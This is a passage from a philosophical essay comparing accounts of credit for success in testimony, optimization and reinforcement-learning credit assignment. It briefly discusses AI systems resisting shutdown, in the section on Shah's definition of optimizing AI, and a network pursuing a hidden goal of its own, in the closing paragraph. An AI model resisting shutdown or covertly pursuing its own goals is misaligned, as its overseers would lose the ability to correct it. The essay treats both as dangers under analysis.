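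Her other examples show how much knowledge the stricter standard would rule out. If the woman next to you on a plane said that her name was Amanda and she was a nurse, you could not tell if she was lying. Pupils who are new to history can't tell that their teacher has the dates of most wars slightly wrong, and three-year-olds can't tell a reliable preschool teacher from an unreliable one. On the stricter standard, none of these people could learn such things by being told. Pritchard notes that some philosophers hold a demanding view of testimony, but it is unpopular, and saving a definition seems a weak reason to accept it.

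### A share of the credit

Perhaps Morris and the passer-by can share the credit. Greco compares the hearer to a footballer who scores an easy goal after a brilliant pass and still deserves credit for it. Pritchard objects that Jenny is mostly trusting another person to be right, whereas the scorer merely benefits from someone else's skill. He contrasts her with someone who believes a city road sign and has plenty of independent reasons to do so. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, since Jenny also has reasons to think that people who give directions are usually right.

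Sosa compares Morris to a quarterback in American football who throws a touchdown pass. The quarterback deserves only part of the credit, because the pass succeeds through the competence of the whole team. Similarly, Morris exercises a small part of a competence that belongs to a group of people who tell each other things, and Sosa thinks that partial credit is enough for knowledge. Lackey replies that Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to the other team or into the crowd but has no idea whether the teammate he throws to is in a good position.

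She adds that Morris could have asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building. The social competence would have been the same, but Morris's belief would have been false, so she credits the individual passer-by with his true belief. This second argument is weaker, because an archer's skill is also the same on the days when she misses, and we still credit her hits to it.

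Sosa also has to withhold partial credit from people who are right by luck. He can do this for Edmund, whose reasoning doesn't explain why his belief is true. Lackey's counterexample is Nolan, who looks into a field and believes that it contains two sheep. He sees one sheep and a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween. A second sheep is standing out of sight behind a rock. Nolan's eyesight explains half of his success, yet he doesn't know that there are two sheep.

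One might reply that Nolan deserves full credit for part of what he believes, whereas Morris deserves part of the credit for his whole belief. Lackey doubts that this distinction is clear. If you can see that a bird is a hawk and an expert tells you that it is a Harris's hawk, you seem to deserve full credit for only part of your belief, as Nolan does, but you still know that the bird is a Harris's hawk.

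She also has an example that doesn't divide up like this. Isabella spends three days on a long proof. As a joke, her roommate Catherine secretly removes a negation sign from one step after the first day and adds one after the second. The changes happen to cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her careful work is plainly part of the reason she is right, but she is also very lucky.

The example depends on where Catherine added the sign. If she put back the one she had removed, Isabella's own steps would be on the page again, and we might be inclined to say that Isabella knows. If Catherine's changes were in different steps, two errors cancelled out, much as the two gusts did for the archer. Sosa can then say that Isabella's success is partly due to her competence without manifesting it. But he would have to explain why Morris's success manifests his competence, and he can't do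 so by pointing to how much Morris's competence contributed, because Isabella's contributed much more.

Sosa returned to Lackey's objection in *John Greco's The Transmission of Knowledge* (2022). He says that a coincidence is not a *mere* coincidence if either thing would have brought the other with it. Morris's belief seems to match the tower's location in this way, since the passer-by would have directed him elsewhere if the tower had been elsewhere. Sosa adds that the belief doesn't have to follow the fact. In Descartes's *cogito*, for example, thinking that you are thinking makes it true. That is a fair point about an unusual belief, but if direction of fit never mattered, Sosa's condition would not exclude Temp, whose hidden helper keeps the room at whatever temperature he is about to believe it is.

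### Passing knowledge on

Greco later stopped trying to find enough ability in the hearer. In *What is Transmission?* (2015), he examines the idea that testimony sometimes passes on knowledge instead of producing it. When a mother tells her three-year-old that there is milk in the fridge, or a city clerk tells a resident where to take plastic bottles, the hearer comes to know without doing the work needed to find out alone. But if a used-car salesman says that a car has never been in an accident, the customer doesn't know it just because he was told, even if the salesman knows it.

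*The Framework Presented* (2020), a chapter of Greco's book on the subject, gives a reason for having two standards. A community mainly needs quality control when it acquires information, but once someone has the information, it mainly needs to give others access to it. In the next chapter, *Joint Agency and the Role of Trust in Testimonial Knowledge* (2020), Greco argues that passing on knowledge is a joint act of speaker and hearer that depends on trust between them. The publisher's description of the book compares this act to giving a gift or passing a ball.

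Morris is probably closer to the resident than to the car buyer, because a stranger who gives directions has nothing to sell. If so, the joint competence of Morris and the passer-by explains his success, and it no longer matters that most of that competence was hers. But then knowledge is no longer always the knower's own achievement.

The account also has trouble with people who learn something without cooperating. In one of Gardiner's examples, an expert decrypts a message, and a trusted assistant, Alison, reads it while a spy disguised as an electrician reads it over her shoulder. Both seem to know what the message says. Gardiner uses the example against Greco's earlier theory, because the spy's remarkable speed-reading stands out as an explanation of his success and Alison's ordinary reading doesn't. The example is also awkward for joint agency, since nobody is cooperating with the spy.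 Greco could say that the spy worked out for himself that the message was reliable. That may be true, but it is odd to need different explanations for two people who read the same sheet of paper.

### How large a share is enough?

Pritchard argues that his own theory avoids the dilemma because it has a separate safety condition. Safety already excludes Barney, so the ability condition can require only that success be creditable to the person's abilities "to a significant degree", which is weak enough to admit Jenny. Her belief is safe as long as the people of the city aren't conspiring to mislead visitors. Safety also excludes Nolan and Isabella, who could easily have been wrong.

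It is hard to say what makes a degree significant. Temp chooses an ordinary-looking thermometer and reads it correctly, just as Jenny chooses an ordinary-looking passer-by and understands her correctly. Temp's hidden helper and Jenny's passer-by do the rest. Both beliefs are safe, so the ability condition has to distinguish them, but Temp's share of the work doesn't look any smaller than Jenny's. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that Pritchard's theory fails to guarantee the right direction of fit, although Pritchard added the ability condition for this purpose. Pritchard (2018) later wrote of an "appropriate explanatory relationship" between safe success and ability. This phrase describes what Temp lacks better than a degree does, but it doesn't specify which relationships are appropriate.

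Gardiner argues that the size of a person's contribution is irrelevant to whether they know something. In one example, Phyllis is at a physics conference and mistakenly asks the hotel receptionist a specialized question. The receptionist happens to know that an expert on the topic is nearby and calls him over. Phyllis learns the answer despite going about it badly. If other physicists are listening and would correct a mistake, it seems even clearer that she knows the answer, although her own abilities matter even less.

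Suppose a traveller asking for directions can recognise and avoid tourists, but can't tell which locals know the way. Suppose also that everyone who doesn't know the way gives a wrong answer.

| Out of 100 passers-by | Right if he asks anyone | Right if he avoids tourists | Gain from his discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 locals who know, 4 tourists, 1 local who doesn't | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
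| 80 locals who know, 15 tourists, 5 locals who don't | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 30 locals who know, 60 tourists, 10 locals who don't | 30% | 75% | 45 points |

The traveller's discernment contributes most in the last town, even though he is wrong a quarter of the time there and has the weakest claim to know. If knowledge required a minimum contribution of 20 points, he would have it in that town but not in the other two.

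In earlier work, Gardiner proposed replacing the threshold with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's idea of an *inus condition*. Such a condition cannot produce a result by itself, but it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that can, even if other sets would also have worked. The spark in the factory fire is an example because it needed oxygen and something to burn, and a fire could have started in some other way. Morris's understanding of what the passer-by said is an inus condition of his being right. Unfortunately, Isabella's careful work seems to be one too, so she may also meet this standard.

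None of these proposals fixes a minimum share, and the table suggests that none exists. It seems more promising to look at how the truth reached the believer. The tower's location affected what the passer-by learned, her knowledge affected what she said, and Morris formed his belief by understanding her words. Each step depends on the one before, and Morris took the last one himself. No such chain connects the room's temperature to Temp's belief. This approach explains the difference between Morris and Temp without measuring anyone's contribution, but it still needs a separate condition to exclude Barney, whose belief also comes from the barn through his eyesight.

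### A bookkeeper and an accounting program

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, met a similar problem in a comment on Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. Shah wanted to use Flint's definition of an optimizing system to say what a capable AI is. He defines a *task* as some surroundings and a target set. An object solves the task if adding it turns the surroundings into an optimizing system for that target. For example, wood in an empty workshop stays as it is, but if you add a capable robot, the workshop tends towards containing a finished chair, even if someone removes a leg halfway through. Shah measures performance by how quickly the system reaches the target and how well it copes with disturbances. He defines an *optimizing AI* as any computer program that solves at least one interesting task.

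He sees that this definition is too broad. A bookkeeper using an accounting program tends towards correct accounts, so the program would count as an optimizing AI. A video game would also count, because the player and the game together tend towards a win.

The definition reverses the removal test, since it is based on adding the program instead of removing it, but its result also depends on who else is there. If the bookkeeper already keeps perfect accounts on paper, adding the program doesn't turn the office into an optimizing system, because it already was one. Under this definition, the same program would solve the task in one office and not in another.

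Shah suggests one might repair the definition by requiring the system to be robust to changes in any human behaviour. This excludes the accounting program. If the bookkeeper types 40 instead of 400, or stops typing, the accounts go wrong and the program does not correct them. A self-sufficient robot that fetches its own wood and repairs its own tools would pass, at least if people only ignore it or leave things in its way.

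But people can also switch the robot off. If "any human behaviour" includes that, a robot must be able to prevent its own shutdown to count as an optimizing AI, so an excellent robot carpenter with a working off switch would not qualify. Shah lists attempts to turn an AI off among the disturbances that more general systems may come to withstand, and treats this resistance as part of the danger, so it would be strange to require it in the definition. A more sensible definition would require the robot to cope with neglect and honest mistakes but not with deliberate shutdown, and someone would have to choose that range, as with Flint's other disturbances.

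Shah doesn't discuss knowledge, but his definition also applies to Morris if the target is his arrival at the tower. With the repair, Morris does better than the passer-by. If she had sent him the wrong way, he would have found no tower and asked someone else, but she would not have noticed if he had walked off in the wrong direction. He also chose the destination. Morris therefore deserves much of the credit for getting to the tower, though he deserves little for being right about where it was when he left the station.

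### Dividing a system into parts

Flint's *duality* is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. In the bookkeeper's office, the bookkeeper and the program can restore an altered entry in the accounts, but the accounts can't repair a damaged program. Duality therefore separates the accounts from the pair that maintains them, but it doesn't divide the credit between the bookkeeper and the program. Greco's joint agency similarly separates the speaker and hearer from the hearer's true belief, without dividing the credit between speaker and hearer.

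Another commenter gave Shah a similar example, which paired a very large model trained on data about the world with an interface that takes requests and works out how to consult the model. Together they might perform a huge range of tasks, though neither would be an optimizing AI alone. Shah replied that he was talking about the whole system.

That answer works for Flint's purposes, since a system can tend towards a target without any part contributing a minimum share. Lackey's dilemma can't arise, because it comes from having to decide whether one particular person knows. But anyone who wants to replace a part, or use it somewhere else, has to ask what that part contributes. Suppose the accounts come out right in the following share of months.

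| Who keeps the accounts | Without the program | With the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A careful bookkeeper | 60% | 98% |
| A careless bookkeeper | 5% | 10% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |

The program adds 38 points in the first row, 5 in the second and none in the third. The Shapley value, game theorists' standard way of dividing a joint result, would give the program a different share with each bookkeeper. So looking at the whole system postpones the question of credit, and the answer still depends on the partner.

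It may not need one. Shah's repair requires the program to succeed in every row, including the last, which makes sense for someone worried about machines that no longer depend on people. But a firm choosing accounting software only needs the program to succeed in the row that describes its own bookkeeper.

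## A learning program that must tell skill from luck

A program that learns by trial and error has to divide credit among its past actions. If it wins a chess game after forty moves, the win is often its only feedback, and it has to work out which moves to repeat. Some may have been mistakes that a careless opponent failed to punish. Marvin Minsky described this *credit assignment problem* in 1961. Reinforcement learning researchers now often describe it as separating skill from luck, and they have formulas for doing so.

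### Return, value and advantage

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, uses its policy to choose an action, and receives a number called a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines three quantities that most methods use. The *return* is the total reward from a run. (Researchers usually count later rewards for slightly less, which the examples below ignore.) The *value* of a state is the average return from that point on if the agent follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much that average changes if the agent takes the action now and then goes back to its policy. If a chess program wins 60% of games from some position, and 70% when it moves its knight next, the knight move has an advantage of 0.1.

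A simple way to train an agent is to make its actions more likely whenever the return is higher than expected. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Alice plays football with children she doesn't know. She plays badly, but her team-mate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even match, this rule gives all her actions a credit of 1, including her mistakes.

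Mesnard and colleagues correct the expectation afterwards. If teams with Megan win 95% of their matches, the expected return was really 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and Alice's actions get credit for only 0.1. The correction has to leave out anything that Alice's actions affected. If it included the final score, the expected return would always equal the actual one, and her actions would never get credit or blame. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness. In an experiment, their program learned much less well when they relaxed the restriction.

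Luck can also make it hard to detect that an action is useful. In another of their experiments, an agent could pick up a key in one room and use it two rooms later to open a door, for a reward of 1. In between, it could collect ten apples, worth 1 each in some runs and 10 each in others, so chance alone could change the return by 90. A standard method took about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. The method with the corrected expectation reached that rate much faster.

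### Splitting a return into skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature. Nature's moves also have advantages, which measure luck.

Suppose the agent is in a state *s* with value V(s). It takes an action, receives a reward *r*, and ends up in a new state *s′*, which depends partly on chance. Write E[V(s′)] for the average value of the new state, given the action but not yet the result of chance. Then

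skill = r + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

luck = V(s′) − E[V(s′)].

The first line is the advantage of the action. The second is how much better the new state is than the agent could have expected after taking that action. When we add the two lines, the average cancels:

skill + luck = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Now add this up over a whole run. The rewards add up to the return. The value of every state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last values remain, and the last is zero because there is nothing left to earn. Therefore

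return = starting value + total skill + total luck.

This holds exactly for every run. The skill and luck terms both average zero over many runs, so bad luck can cancel good luck, unlike in the averaged version of Yudkowsky's measure.

Pan and Schölkopf's example is a lottery in which two people pick their favourite numbers and one of them wins a million dollars. Suppose each set of numbers has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. Ignoring the ticket price, each player's expected winnings are $0.10 both before and after choosing, so neither choice has any advantage. The draw then contributes $999,999.90 of luck for the winner and −$0.10 for the loser.

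The price of the ticket makes the example more interesting. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and the winner buys one on half of the days when she passes the shop. Buying loses her $0.90 on average and walking past costs nothing, so her starting value is −$0.45 and buying has an advantage of −$0.45. Her profit divides up as

999,999 = −0.45 − 0.45 + 999,999.90.

She made a slightly bad decision and had extraordinary luck.

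In tests on simplified Atari games, estimating luck separately improved performance in games with randomness but made little difference in games without it.

### Actions that depend on each other

An advantage measures one action at a time, but some actions are useful only in combination. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit with the Shapley value. To calculate it, we imagine the contributors joining one by one, note how much the result improves when each joins, and average over every possible order. The careful bookkeeper's success rate was 60% alone and 98% with the accounting program. The program adds nothing if it joins first and 38 points if it joins second, so its share is 19 points and hers is 79. With the careless bookkeeper, the program's share is 2.5 points.

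Li and colleagues treat the actions in a run as the contributors. To leave an action out, they replace it with one from a baseline policy and simulate what would have happened next. They tested the method on SkillLuck, a 100-step task in which the first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the reward is 1 if the final action is right and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start decides whether the agent gets a reward of about the same size, and its later actions don't affect the reward. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and finish correctly, which earns twice as much on average as the luck branch.

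To see how the credit works, suppose an agent that still acts at random takes the skill branch, gets the final action right and receives a reward of 1.

| Actions replaced by random ones | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 |
| The first | 0.75 |
| The last | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Replacing the first action lowers the expected reward by 0.25 if the right final action is still in place, and by nothing if a random one has replaced it, so the first action's share is the average, 0.125. The final action's share is 0.375. The two shares add up to 0.5, the amount by which this run beat the average. The advantages also add up to 0.5, but the final action gets all of it, because both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that will finish at random, so choosing the skill branch has no advantage. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, since the final action mattered only because of the first.

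They predicted that their method would give the final action no credit on the luck branch, and would give the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. Both predictions held. They also predicted that hindsight credit assignment would fail, because this older method measures how much more likely an action looks once the run's ending is known, and both branches end with the same observation.

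To test whether better credit led to better learning, Li and colleagues compared their method with ten others, including the one from Mesnard and colleagues but not the one from Pan and Schölkopf. They trained each method from 50 random starting points, for up to 3,000 runs of the task. A method succeeded if, for 200 runs in a row, it chose correctly more than 90% of the time wherever the choice mattered. When the rewards had no added noise, several older methods did as well as theirs or better, though hindsight credit assignment failed, as predicted. The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, this noise typically shifts the return by almost 30 points, while the right choices earn at most 1. With the noise added, their method did better than all the others, and the two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, failed.

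The method handles noise by reusing the original random events in each simulation wherever the state and action are unchanged, so the effects of those events cancel out in the comparison. This requires a simulator that can restart from any point, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

The experiment shows that this kind of credit helps a program learn, but the credit in a single run doesn't always reflect skill. The lottery winner would almost certainly have lost with any other numbers, so the Shapley calculation credits her choice of numbers with nearly the whole million. Over many draws the credit averages zero, so it would not mislead a program for long, but for this one ticket it measures how much the win depended on a lucky guess. Pan and Schölkopf's answer of zero is better here, because they assess the choice before the draw.

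### The expert who scores nothing

Pan and Schölkopf's skill term has a stranger defect. Suppose only one of a puzzle's ten possible answers is right. One person guesses at random and happens to be right, while an expert always knows the answer.

| Who gives the right answer | Starting value | Skill | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The guesser | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The expert | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The guesser gets a high score for skill and the expert gets none, because an advantage compares an action with what the same agent usually does, and the expert always takes the same action. The guess also counts as the guesser's own action, so none of its success counts as luck. Virtue epistemologists would instead say that the expert, not the guesser, was right through ability.

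The scores do make sense as instructions for learning, because the guesser should give this answer more often and the expert has nothing to change. The expert's competence is still in the equation, but all of it is in the starting value. Li and colleagues' method also gives no credit on average to an agent that already follows the best policy, when the agent's own policy is the baseline.

To measure competence, we need a baseline from outside the agent. Pan and Schölkopf's equation implies a result that Kakade and Langford published in 2002: one policy's value equals another's plus the average total advantage of the first policy's actions, measured against the second. If the guesser is the baseline, the expert's advantage is 0.9 every time, and adding that to the guesser's value of 0.1 gives the expert's value of 1. The guesser's own advantage is 0.9 one time in ten and −0.1 otherwise, which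 averages to zero. This ranks the two correctly only on average. When the guesser is right, both score 0.9, much as the lucky and skilled coin flippers both scored 10 bits.

Poker researchers have a practical reason to want the starting value itself. In a 2015 match, professionals beat the program Claudico by a margin that players consider huge, yet after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reduces this uncertainty by subtracting an estimate of how much the cards helped or hurt a player. When a player's strategy is known, the method also subtracts the effect of that player's random choices, which good poker requires. With perfect estimates and knowledge of every player's strategy, each hand would give the same figure, the player's average winnings. In effect, the method rearranges Pan and Schölkopf's equation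 to find the starting value. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, uses this method with estimates from a near-optimal strategy and reports that 5,000 hands then give the same precision as about 150,000 hands without it. A consistent expert keeps a high score under this method, though the score still depends on the opponent.

### Scoring the two gusts

Sosa's archer, whose arrow one gust blew off course and another blew back, is a test of the luck term. None of these researchers discusses her, but the calculation is easy. Let a hit be worth 1 and suppose that her shot has a 0.9 chance of hitting when it leaves the bow. If it hits undisturbed, the flight contributes 0.1 of luck. With the gusts, the first lowers the chance from 0.9 to almost 0 and the second raises it to 1, so the luck is

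−0.9 + 1 = 0.1.

The total luck after the release is the same, because it always equals the result minus 0.9, whatever happens on the way. Dividing a return into total skill and total luck therefore can't distinguish an apt shot from one that two accidents saved.

The separate terms can distinguish an undisturbed flight, which has no large terms, from the shot with the gusts, which has a large loss followed by a large gain. They also help with a question Turri's view left open, which is how regular the wind must be before it stops being an intervention. For example, a second gust might follow the first only sometimes, but bring the arrow back whenever it does.

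| How often a second gust follows | Luck from the first gust | Luck from the second gust | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost never | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Half the time | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nine times in ten | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As the wind becomes more regular, the record shows less and less sign of an accident. Intervening luck is therefore a matter of degree, which seems right, though anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict on whether the shot was apt still has to choose a cutoff in the table.

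Barney's luck comes earlier, when he stops opposite a real barn. He had a 10% chance of doing so in his district, so stopping there counts as 0.9 of luck, and looking at the barn adds none. This separates his environmental luck from the archer's intervening luck. But the figure depends on where the record starts and what area it covers. His luck falls to 0.01 if he could have stopped anywhere in the country, where 99% of apparent barns are real, and to zero if the record begins after he has stopped.

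The decomposition does worst with Temp, because it gives him the same scores as a person who reads a working thermometer. His hidden helper makes him certain to be right, so his starting value is 1 and his skill and luck are both zero. The starting value combines an agent's ability with everything helpful in its surroundings, and the equation doesn't separate them.

### What someone has to supply

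These formulas are more precise than anything in the theory of knowledge, but they don't define credit. Pignatelli and colleagues compare nine measures of an action's influence and find no agreement on which, if any, is credit. Each measure also needs information that is hard to supply in the two older debates.

Telling skill from luck requires a boundary between the agent and everything else. Alice's team-mate Megan falls outside it, so Megan's good play counts as Alice's luck. Whether an agent's own random choices fall inside depends on the method. Pan and Schölkopf count them as skill, while Burch and colleagues can treat them as chance. Mesnard and colleagues treat even an agent's later actions as chance when assessing an earlier one. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, use rock-paper-scissors to show why this matters. The game has no dice or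 cards, so a method that counts only such things as luck finds none, yet when both players choose at random, it is natural to call the result pure luck. In theories of knowledge the boundary is easier to draw, since the believer is a person, but Lackey's dilemma concerns how much of a success must come from inside it. Flint's definition of optimization has no such boundary, so it can't assign credit to a part of the system.

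Assigning credit also requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can completely change which steps get credit. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent takes 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If the baseline is random behaviour, the steps get nearly equal credit, with somewhat less after the door. If the baseline is a policy that already walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, and the credit goes to fetching the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that the simpler policy would not have made. Measures of optimization similarly depend on the choice of default distribution. Virtue epistemologists don't name a baseline, though they would need something like one to say how much an ability contributed.

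Finally, someone has to specify the reward. This is easy in a game, and in the theory of knowledge the target is truth. For optimization, the target is often in dispute. If a trained network pursued a goal of its own in new conditions, as Filan feared, its actions would score badly on the training reward against any sensible baseline. We could not tell from the scores alone whether the network had become incompetent or was competently pursuing something else.
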